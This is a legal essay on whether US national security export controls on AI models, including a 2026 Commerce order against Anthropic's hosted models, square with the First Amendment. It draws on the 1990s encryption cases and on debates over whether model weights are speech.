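# National security controls on AI models and the First Amendment

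## What the government seeks to control, and the questions a court asks

National security controls on AI models are orders and rules that limit who may publish, export or use a model because the government fears what an adversary could do with it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, until Commerce withdrew the order.

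The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts hold the President and federal agencies to the same limit. A licence requirement raises no First Amendment question when it covers jet engines, but a serious one when it covers scientific papers. AI models fall somewhere in between, because a model is a machine that does work and also a file that people publish, study and use to generate text. The strength of the free-speech claim depends a good deal on which part of the model the government seeks to control.

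### From research paper to single answer

Research comes before any model, and a paper describes a training method in words and equations for other researchers to read and test. The government could try to classify such work, which would mean forbidding publication and punishing anyone who published anyway, as it does with sensitive nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat that statute as the precedent for a similar law for AI, which would also cover research done outside government.

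Training code is the program that turns data into a model. Programmers write it as source code, which people can read. A computer then translates it into object code, which the machine can run but hardly anyone can read. A foreign laboratory that obtained the training code would still need the data and a great many chips.

Model weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a model learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, they are the working model, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an adversary can also remove the developer's restrictions, alter the model for malicious ends or study it to build a competitor.

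Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the stricter label "open source" for models whose developers release the essential components, such as code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, change and share the model for any purpose. The weights matter most for security, since a user can run the model without the training data.

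Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Because the developer still controls the model, it can filter requests, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Anthropic offered Fable and Mythos as hosted models, which is why it could turn them off within hours.

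A narrower control would leave the model running but forbid particular outputs, such as code for a missile guidance system sent to a user in a restricted country. Just Security argues that existing export rules already cover some outputs of this kind. Those rules define controlled information by what it helps someone build or operate, whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

### The security case

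The government's case starts from what a capable model can help its users do. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security on the chips that train and run models, says that foreign rivals could use advanced models to develop more effective weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to carry out cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption and disinformation. A related worry led to the June order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic of the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the two models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

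Some of the supporting evidence comes from the developers. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, report that in summer 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed biological expertise in their models that often exceeded that of human experts. The Law Reform Institute, a research group whose work Just Security published, tested for weapons knowledge more directly. With help from a specialist in arms export rules, its researchers put plain questions to public models from four leading US developers, without trying to bypass the safeguards. Every model gave information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The researchers did not build anything to check the answers, so the test does not show whether a weapon made from this information would work.

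According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international safety report found that models can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments. It is unclear how much this help raises the actual risk, because biological and chemical weapons are hard to make in practice. The report also found that rules against harmful cyber uses can slow down defenders, who look for the same software flaws as attackers in order to fix them.

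Open-weight models also raise the question of when a control should apply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights, and that users can get around its safeguards by further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk as irreversible and calls for developers to test for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still do some good after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. If these writers are right, punishing a developer after release is too late, and the most effective controls apply before the upload, but those are also the hardest to justify under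 the First Amendment.

Opponents of the controls dispute both the benefit and the method. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption export rules of the 1990s, argues that free expression now requires access to AI tools and that withholding the best of them makes nobody safer. Not all developers go that far. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that the June order did not follow a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

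### Export controls and who runs them

An export control is a federal rule that restricts the movement of goods, services, technology or information to foreign countries and people. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes an American system split among three departments. The Treasury enforces sanctions against countries, groups and individuals. The State Department licenses weapons exports. The Commerce Department, through the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles dual-use items, which have civilian uses but could also serve an army, a terrorist group or a police force. Much commercial AI is dual-use. Congress gave Commerce its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

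Under the EAR the bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and an exporter may need a licence to send a listed item to a given country. The bureau can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or for what purpose. It can impose this requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which specifies the exports that need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. The bureau had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The June order was also an "is informed" letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

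If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in its own office, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's country, even though nothing has left the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, but an engineer on a work visa is, so a company may need a licence to show a controlled file to one of its own employees.

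In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security added an entry for model weights to the control list through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The entry covered certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which the bureau never enforced. The bureau formally removed the entry on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unless it writes a new entry, the bureau has to rely on its powers over particular users and uses, and on letters to individual companies.

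The EAR also exclude published material, roughly anything the public can get and is free to share. Weights that anyone may download and share seem to fit that description. Officials who want to control an open-weight model therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to act before its release.

### The order of the questions

A court may never reach the First Amendment. Judges generally prefer to avoid constitutional rulings where they can, and a judge can set aside an order if the statute gave Commerce no power to issue it. Harvard Law Review published such an argument against the June letter, reasoning that using a hosted model does not release the underlying technology to the user, so there may be no export to license. When judges do take up a free-speech claim, they address the questions below in roughly this order, though they sometimes assume the answer to an early question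 and decide the case on a later one.

A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers what the government wants to control. It plainly covers a research paper. The question arose for source code in the encryption cases of the 1990s, especially *Bernstein v. Department of State*. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous models, expect courts to extend coverage to training algorithms and to the text that people produce with a model, but probably not to weights. Without coverage, the free-speech claim fails and the government needs only a rational basis for its rule, though the government may still win even if the First Amendment applies.

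A court next asks whether the rule is a prior restraint, meaning an order or licence requirement that stops expression before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. When the government prosecutes someone after publication, a jury and the public can judge the words for themselves, but when an official refuses permission to publish, others may never learn what the speaker wanted to say.

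Judges also ask whether a rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule restricts expression because of its subject or message, while a content-neutral rule applies for some other reason, as a limit on loudspeaker volume does. This distinction is hard to apply to AI models. A ban on answers about designing pathogens names a subject, which suggests that it is content-based. The government can reply that it is concerned with what the answer enables someone to do and is not trying to suppress an idea.

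The level of scrutiny depends largely on that classification. Most content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest pursued without burdening much more speech than necessary. Judges readily accept national security as a compelling interest, so the argument under strict scrutiny is usually about the means. A complete shutdown fails strict scrutiny if better filters or closer monitoring would deal with the danger just as well, but it might still survive intermediate scrutiny.

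The government then has to prove its case. Much depends on deference, the weight a court gives to the government's judgement of a security danger. Judges know that they have no intelligence service and few technical staff. In June, Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed officials. Safety researchers would call this a dispute about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A judge who examined the evidence closely might conclude that the order had done considerable harm for little gain in security, while a deferential judge might accept the government's assessment without comparing the models.

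A challenger must also decide how much of a rule to attack. In a facial challenge, the challenger asks the court to strike down the whole rule, while in an as-applied challenge, the challenger asks it to stop the government from enforcing the rule against one person in particular circumstances. If Congress required a licence for every open-weight release above some level of capability, a trade association might bring a facial challenge as soon as the law took effect. A university laboratory that was refused a licence might challenge only that refusal, and if it won, the law would still stand for everyone else.

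Facial challenges are harder to win than as-applied challenges. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over state laws on social media, the Supreme Court held that the challengers had to show that the laws' unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with the constitutional ones. It sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. A general AI licensing law would also have a wide range of applications, some of which the government could easily defend. An order addressed to a single company, like the one in June, gives a court a much narrower set of facts.

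The controls described above bring different questions to the front:

| Control | Question it chiefly raises |
|---|---|
| Classifying a research paper | Prior restraint: may the government stop publication in advance? |
| Licensing the export of training code | Content: does the rule aim at the ideas in the code or at what the program does? |
| Licensing an open-weight release | Coverage: does the First Amendment apply to weights at all? |
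| Barring foreign nationals from hosted access | Statutory power: is remote use of a model an export? |
| Forbidding particular outputs | Scrutiny: must a rule that names forbidden subjects meet the strict test? |

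## Source code as speech: the encryption export cases of the 1990s

The idea that the First Amendment protects software comes largely from three lawsuits over encryption. Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics, Philip Karn a software engineer and Peter Junger a law professor. Each wanted to distribute encryption source code, and the government told each that he needed an export licence first. Anyone who argues that export controls on AI models violate the First Amendment has to start from these cases, so the strength of that argument depends partly on how much of the judges' opinions is still good law.

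### Why encryption needed an arms licence

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, it was used mainly by governments and armies. By the 1990s, banks used it in their cash machines, companies wanted it for trade over the internet, and university mathematicians studied it openly. American intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications, feared that they would soon collect messages they could not read. The appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999) quotes a State Department official's warning that encryption could hide the messages of foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers. The government had no legal power to stop Americans from using encryption within the United States, so it turned to export controls, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption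 Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999), a commentary by practising lawyers.

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which items count as "defense articles" and require a licence to export them. The State Department kept the resulting Munitions List, which included encryption software along with tanks, body armour and radar. Anyone unsure whether the list covered an item could ask the department to decide by filing a "commodity jurisdiction request". Exporting a listed item without a licence could lead to seizure and criminal liability, as EPIC's *amicus brief* in Karn's appeal explained.

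The State Department's rules controlled information less strictly than equipment. According to Patel (1996), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, the rules exempted "technical data" (roughly, the information needed to design, build or operate a defence article) once it was in the public domain, for instance in a bookshop or a library. A defence article, however, stayed under control no matter how widely it had spread. The department classed encryption software as a defence article, so publishing a program did not free it from control.

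Software companies found the munitions rules intolerable and pressed to be regulated under the Commerce Department's milder ones. On November 15, 1996, President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption to Commerce by executive order, and Commerce issued its rules on December 30. FindLaw's lawyers call this a classic political compromise, because the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Agency and the FBI all kept a role in reviewing licences. Under the order, officials were to control encryption software for its functional capacity "rather than because of any informational value of such software", a distinction that became the government's main defence in court.

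Commerce treated encryption more strictly than other software. Under the new rules, posting an encryption program on a website counted as an export unless whoever posted it took precautions to keep it from leaving the country. The usual exclusions for published material and fundamental research did not apply. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, though the rules made exceptions for some commercial products. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. The rules did not allow courts to review a final refusal.

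Exporting encryption code on a disk required a licence, but exporting the same code in a printed book did not. However, the Commerce Department reserved the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read.

The EAR's exclusion for published material seems to cover open model weights today, but a later president could try to withdraw it for them on security grounds, as Clinton did for encryption. The developer of an open-weight model would then have to rely on the First Amendment, as Bernstein did.

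### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output from which nobody can work out the input. He thought the distinction absurd, since a programmer could easily build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote one called Snuffle to prove it. He described the method in a paper with equations and in two C programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one and compiled the program into object code.

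On June 30, 1992, Bernstein asked the State Department whether it controlled the paper and the programs. The department replied in August that Snuffle was a defence article, but did not make clear whether that included the paper. He asked again in July 1993, listing the paper, the two programs and two sets of English instructions separately. In October the department told him that all five were defence articles, which gave him good reason to think that he needed an arms licence to publish a mathematics paper. He sued in February 1995. In June, some twenty months after telling him that all five items were defence articles, the department wrote that the paper did not appear to be controlled.

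Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled three times in Bernstein's case in sixteen months. In April 1996 she found no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French, and concluded that "source code is speech" (EFF, 1996). That ruling only denied the government's request to dismiss the case, which allowed Bernstein's claim to proceed. In December 1996 she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, though she rejected most of his complaints that the rules were vague. By then President Clinton had moved encryption licensing to the Commerce Department. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel struck down the new rules as well (*Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, 1997).

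Patel addressed a statutory argument before turning to the Constitution. The export control statute had lapsed, and the President was keeping the EAR in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars him from restricting the export of "information or informational materials". Bernstein argued that this phrase covered encryption code. Patel disagreed because Congress had made an exception for items under existing national security controls, and she read the exception to include items that officials added later. The argument matters less for exports now that Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

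On the First Amendment, Patel thought the exception for print undermined the government's case. Its lawyers conceded at the hearing that someone with a little more time and skill could turn printed code into a working program. The foreigners who posed the greatest threat were also the most likely to make that effort, so the rule would stop only the less capable ones. She accepted that encryption software is highly functional but called it "functional speech".

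Patel did not think this put code beyond regulation. She thought both sides exaggerated, Bernstein by writing as if the consequences of speech stopped mattering once a court recognised it as speech, and the government by writing as if it could separate what code does from what it communicates. Her injunction was also narrow. It protected Bernstein and anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, and she suspended it two weeks later while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

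### The Ninth Circuit panel

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld Patel's judgment by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion. Bernstein had challenged the whole licensing scheme without applying for a licence. Under Supreme Court precedent, he could do so only if the scheme (1) gave officials real power to discriminate against speech or speakers they disliked and (2) was closely connected to expression. Fletcher readily found the first condition met, because she thought a standard of "national security and foreign policy interests" was little better than no standard.

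To decide whether the rules were closely connected to expression, Fletcher looked at how cryptographers use source code. Bernstein had filed statements from programmers and cryptographers, which the government did not rebut. These experts explained that the details of a cryptographic method matter a great deal, and that code expresses them more exactly than English. Colleagues can also compile the code and test whether the method is secure. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. She wrote that if the government required a licence to publish equations, nobody would doubt that the requirement was a prior restraint.

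The government replied that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine without conveying any information to the user, and that the rules targeted only this function. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. More important, she reasoned, if any amount of function removed protection, the government could license ordinary speech once computers could respond to spoken commands, as they now can.

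The government also compared the export rules to a building code, which applies to everyone and affects a newspaper only when it builds a printing plant. Fletcher thought the comparison failed because the encryption rules applied to scientific writing directly and all the time. As evidence that self-censorship was already occurring, she quoted a National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had good reason to hide their dissatisfaction with the export rules, since the same officials decided their licence applications.

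Fletcher held the rules unconstitutional on three grounds taken together: they burdened scientific expression by requiring a licence before publication, they gave officials boundless discretion, and they lacked the procedural safeguards of *Freedman v. Maryland*, chiefly a short deadline and prompt court review. An application could remain with the President indefinitely. Direct and immediate harm to the country might have justified even a prior restraint, but the government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would cause such harm, so the panel did not have to weigh the danger.

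Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. "We do not hold that all software is expressive," she wrote, and she expressed no view on object code, because Snuffle did not include any. She also left open whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral. Under this reasoning, Congress could probably have repaired much of the scheme by adding clear criteria, deadlines and access to a court. But the judgment went further than the reasoning and also covered the parts of the regulations on hardware and object code, because Fletcher declined to rewrite the regulations line by line to save those parts. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) records that the government objected to both points when it asked for a rehearing.

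Judge Myron Bright cast the second vote with evident hesitation. He joined Fletcher's opinion because programmers do communicate in source code, but he also saw merit in the dissent's point that encryption code controls computers and in that respect deserves no protection. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case. Bright joined the opinion in full, so FindLaw's lawyers went a little far in concluding that the decision represented "the views essentially of a single judge", but a larger panel could easily have decided the other way.

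In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that source code is mainly a tool. Engineers write it because writing object code by hand would take far too long, and they can turn source code into object code with a few keystrokes. Most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages private and have no interest in reading the code. Nelson therefore regarded exporting it as conduct that is only occasionally expressive. He would have lifted the injunction and sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to his own academic work, an argument Nelson thought might well succeed.

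Fletcher and Nelson both accepted that a scientist can express ideas in code, so they were closer than the vote suggests. They disagreed about whether to focus on the cryptographers who wrote and read the code, as Fletcher did, or on everyone who might receive it, as Nelson did. This choice would matter even more for model weights, because far more people run them than study them.

### Karn: the book and the disk

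Karn's case concerned source code that the State Department controlled on disk but not in print. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* prints the source code for a number of encryption methods. According to Karn's *amended complaint*, there are 14, and several were already available from internet sites outside the United States. In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether the book needed an export licence, and the department said no. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department told him it was a defence article. After two failed appeals within the department, he sued in September 1995.

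Karn lost in March 1996, a few weeks before Patel's first ruling in Bernstein's case. Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, began by describing the dispute as a political question for Congress and the President. The court did not consider Karn's administrative law argument that the department had acted arbitrarily in treating the disk and the book differently, because the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing what counts as a defence article. Both sides agreed that the bar did not cover constitutional claims.

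Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code on Karn's disk together with its comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores. In a footnote he declined to rule on code without comments, though he added that source code is "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function".

Even assuming that the code was speech, Richey found the rule content-neutral, because the government feared what foreigners would do with the program and had no objection to any idea in it. He applied the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien*, the Supreme Court's 1968 decision on burning draft cards. Karn did not dispute that the government had the power to regulate, as the test requires, but he argued that banning export of the disk achieved nothing. People abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet, he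 said, and the National Security Agency could break some of the methods anyway. Richey treated this as a disagreement with policy and refused to look into it, writing, "The Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision."

Karn's argument, like Anthropic's in June 2026, was about marginal risk. Richey's answer shows that a developer can get past the question of whether the First Amendment applies and still lose. Intermediate scrutiny does little to constrain the government if a judge will not ask how much danger a restriction prevents.

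Richey and Patel also reached opposite conclusions about the exception for print. Karn admitted that using the code from the book took more time and effort than using it from the disk, and Richey found this reason enough to treat them differently. The judges applied different tests. Richey considered the point under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, where the government needs only a rational reason, while Patel was considering a prior restraint, which courts presume to be invalid. Karn challenged only the rules on technical data as a prior restraint. Richey held that he had no standing to do so, because the department had not applied those rules to him and so they had not injured him. Richey never asked whether the licence system as a whole gave officials too much discretion, the question that decided Bernstein's case.

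Karn appealed, but while the appeal was pending, control over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the district court. Venable (1998), Karn's law firm, then renewed the First Amendment claim against the Commerce rules, but had to tell the court that a judge in Ohio had expressly disagreed with Patel.

### Junger: protected, but under a milder test

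Peter Junger, who brought the Ohio case, taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to post on its website some encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. He sued in August 1996, according to the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. The following summer he asked Commerce to classify his work, and it found that four of his five programs were on the control list. The first chapter of his textbook could be exported in print, but an electronic edition would need a licence if it contained any of the controlled software.

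Judge James Gwin ruled against Junger in July 1998. He called encryption source code "inherently functional" and saw no real difference between encryption software and encryption hardware. He thought people usually export such code to transfer a capability rather than communicate an idea. Nelson relied on this reasoning in his Bernstein dissent a year later.

A three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, unanimously reversed Gwin in April 2000 in *Junger v. Daley*. In the panel's opinion, Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate with each other. He held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) had urged a similar result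 in a brief, arguing that protection is clearest when scholars use code to communicate their research.

Gwin had relied on what code does to deny it protection altogether, but Martin considered function at the later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a rule. For that stage he pointed to intermediate scrutiny and *O'Brien*, the test Richey had applied to Karn, but described a more demanding version of it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce them directly and materially. Martin accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but found that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did so here.

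The court never applied this test. Commerce had changed the rules after the judges heard the case, so Martin sent it back to Gwin to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge. Junger won a ruling that the First Amendment covers source code, but not one that the export controls were unlawful. If the case had continued, the result would have depended on how much proof the government had to produce, a question Martin and Richey had answered very differently.

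Fromer's *Constitutional Law* (2001), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticised Martin's holding as "too sweeping". She proposed using the Supreme Court's test for symbolic conduct, under which conduct counts as speech if someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. In her view, code is like a recipe, which can teach a cook or simply instruct a machine. Junger's programs passed the test because he wrote them to teach students who could read them, but a script that a web browser downloads and runs without anyone looking at it would fail. She argued that most code on the internet is like that script, so a challenge to a whole statute would probably fail.

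Her test fits the way people use software better than a rule that all source code is speech. It is harder to apply, though, because protection would depend on purpose and audience. The same file could be speech on a course website and only a tool inside a browser, so a licensing official would have to guess who was going to read it. Martin's rule avoids this guesswork, but it protects a good deal of code that nobody reads and leaves all the difficult questions for the next stage of the analysis.

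### What is left as precedent

The Ninth Circuit opinion, the most detailed of the appellate rulings and the most favourable to publishers of code, lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing, and on September 30, 1999, the court ordered a larger panel to rehear the case and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). A withdrawn opinion binds no court, although a judge may still find its reasoning persuasive.

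The larger panel never heard the case because Commerce relaxed the rules in January 2000. One new provision allowed Commerce to exempt "publicly available" encryption source code, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Another, which Fromer quotes, allowed exports of encryption products to individuals, companies and other non-government users. But when Martin described the amended rules that April, most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence unless an exception applied.

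On April 11, 2000, the Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back to Patel. Bernstein amended his complaint again, arguing that the remaining rules were still too burdensome. In July 2003 Patel held that he had no standing to challenge them, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. Her ruling ended the case in the government's favour without revisiting her earlier opinion that source code is speech.

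In 1999, FindLaw's lawyers were certain that the Supreme Court would eventually take up the issue, but it ruled in none of the three cases. Each time the government changed the rules, which it can do whenever it chooses, the courts had to start again with the new ones. When Commerce withdrew its order on Anthropic's models in 2026, it also removed the most obvious occasion for a court to rule on it.

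The common claim that courts "held that code is speech" is much too broad. Only one appellate holding from the encryption cases survives, the Sixth Circuit's in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It binds the federal trial courts of Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and judges elsewhere may choose whether to follow it. Some still cite it. The court in *Green v. Department of Justice* quoted its reasoning with approval, while the judge in *CDK Global v. Brnovich* found that it did not help the party relying on it. Later disputes over code that unlocks DVDs, in *Universal v. Corley* (Newman, 2001), and over files for printing guns, in *Defense Distributed*, depended more on what a file does.

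Patel's rulings are well known but have limited legal force. A district court's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls her 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment, but does not mention the withdrawn appeal opinion or Bernstein's defeat in 2003.

The claim also covers too many kinds of code. The appeals judges considered source code, and both Fletcher and Martin protected it partly because trained people can read it. Fletcher expressly declined to rule on object code. Nobody in these cases asked about anything like model weights, which are roughly files of numbers that no programmer wrote and hardly anyone can interpret.

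The record doesn't give the government much support either. Richey only assumed that the First Amendment applied, and the appeals court sent his case back without ruling on his reasoning. The Sixth Circuit reversed Gwin, the one judge who denied protection outright. Nelson dissented, and even he thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own work.

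## Whether model weights and model outputs are speech

A developer distributes weights mainly to people who want to run them, while a user asks for an output to read it. A court could find that the First Amendment covers one but not the other, so the two need separate arguments.

### The case against covering weights

In early 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and some academics replied that courts might find First Amendment problems in export controls on publishing weights, and cited the encryption cases. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, answered that those cases do not extend to weights. He argues that code is speech only when its expressive function outweighs its practical one. Computers use weights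 to turn prompts into answers, he says, but people do not use them to exchange ideas and could hardly do so, because nobody can read them.

Rozenshtein's rule about function draws on Orin Kerr, a legal scholar who criticised the *Junger* decision soon after it came out. Kerr imagined an inventor who wants to explain how a new padlock works. The best way is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that does not make padlocks speech. If everything that taught people about itself counted as speech, a bank robbery would count too.

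Kerr makes a good point, but the encryption judges did not weigh expression against function as Rozenshtein proposes. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher refused to deny protection because of function and did not say at what point function would justify doing so. In *Junger*, Martin considered function only after finding that the First Amendment applied. A trial judge in Ohio, where *Junger* is binding, would probably have to ask whether people use weights to exchange ideas at all before considering their practical use. Rozenshtein describes a spectrum with no clear line between speech and non-speech, though he thinks weights fall comfortably on the non-speech side.

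To show that nobody can read weights, Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't interpret the weights. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein added that people don't write weights either, because a training process produces them. They apply the test for symbolic conduct that Fromer proposed for code and conclude that weights will almost never pass it.

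One difficulty is that what people can read depends on their tools. As proof that weights are opaque, the three writers cite the months and the great deal of computing power that leading experts needed to begin to understand a medium-sized model. But those experts were studying weights, and anyone checking their findings would need the same file. Object code raises a similar problem. Patel, the trial judge in *Bernstein*, thought object code was protected too, because it still contains the text of the source program. Rozenshtein calls that a mistake and notes that later courts have avoided repeating it.

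Another objection is that weights are not instructions. The code tells the computer what to multiply and add, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who thinks weights are speech, relies heavily on this distinction between code and data. But the distinction does not settle whether weights are speech, because Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, also say that models are not code and still conclude that they are not speech. Rozenshtein considered whether weights deserve the protection of scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph. He replied that people use a seismograph's record to describe the world, whereas they mainly use weights to make a computer do something. That reply works whether weights are called instructions or data.

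### The case for covering weights

Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a law on the size, design or distribution of language models regulates "pure speech" and has to pass strict scrutiny. He reasons that the training data consists of speech, that people choose and weight that data so that the model will represent the world in a certain way, and that the finished weights encode this representation. He limits the claim to language models, and says a model of protein folding would get only whatever protection scientific data gets.

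Language models are made from speech, but it is unclear why that should protect the result. Paradis points out that nobody can read the etchings on a CD-ROM either, and that encoding a text does not normally remove its protection. But a CD reproduces the recording that someone put on it, while a model mostly produces sentences that nobody in the training data wrote. Paradis accepts that a model abstracts its data much further than ordinary compression does, but says there is no reason in existing doctrine why this should matter. A judge considering the question for the first time could equally ask for a reason to extend the doctrine to models.

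Paradis's point about human choice has better support. As he notes, the Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* treated choosing and arranging other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the sorting. Developers put a lot of effort into selecting training data. However, a model's users never see that data, whereas readers of an anthology see the pieces its editor chose. The developer's choices reach users only as tendencies in the model's answers. Paradis thinks that is enough, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

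Paradis also denies that speech needs an intelligible message. Courts protect instrumental music, which has no literal meaning. Justice Samuel Alito suggested in *Moody* that strict scrutiny should be reserved for rules aimed at the expression of distinct ideas, but Paradis says that would mean revisiting decades of settled law.

Paradis's strongest evidence comes from China, where officials audit training data and test answers to make sure that models express approved ideas. A government that wants to control what people think has good reason to control models. This strongly supports protecting models against rules that favour one viewpoint, but it gives much weaker support to Paradis's conclusion that every limit on a model's size or release deserves strict scrutiny.

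Researchers have a narrower argument. The 2024 comment warned that export controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". A laboratory that reports a hidden flaw inside a model must share the weights for others to test its finding, much as cryptographers had to share code. Kerr's padlock analogy is an obvious reply, since a locksmith also learns by taking locks apart, and that does not make locks speech. Still, a researcher who sends weights to colleagues with a paper about them has a far better First Amendment claim than a company that uploads them for anyone to run. The researcher's claim would suit an as-applied challenge but would not protect most downloads.

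The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that free expression now requires access to AI tools, which does not depend on whether anyone reads weights. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, likewise describes AI as a pervasive tool for communication and creating knowledge in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The law gives such tools some protection. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though paper and ink are not themselves speech.

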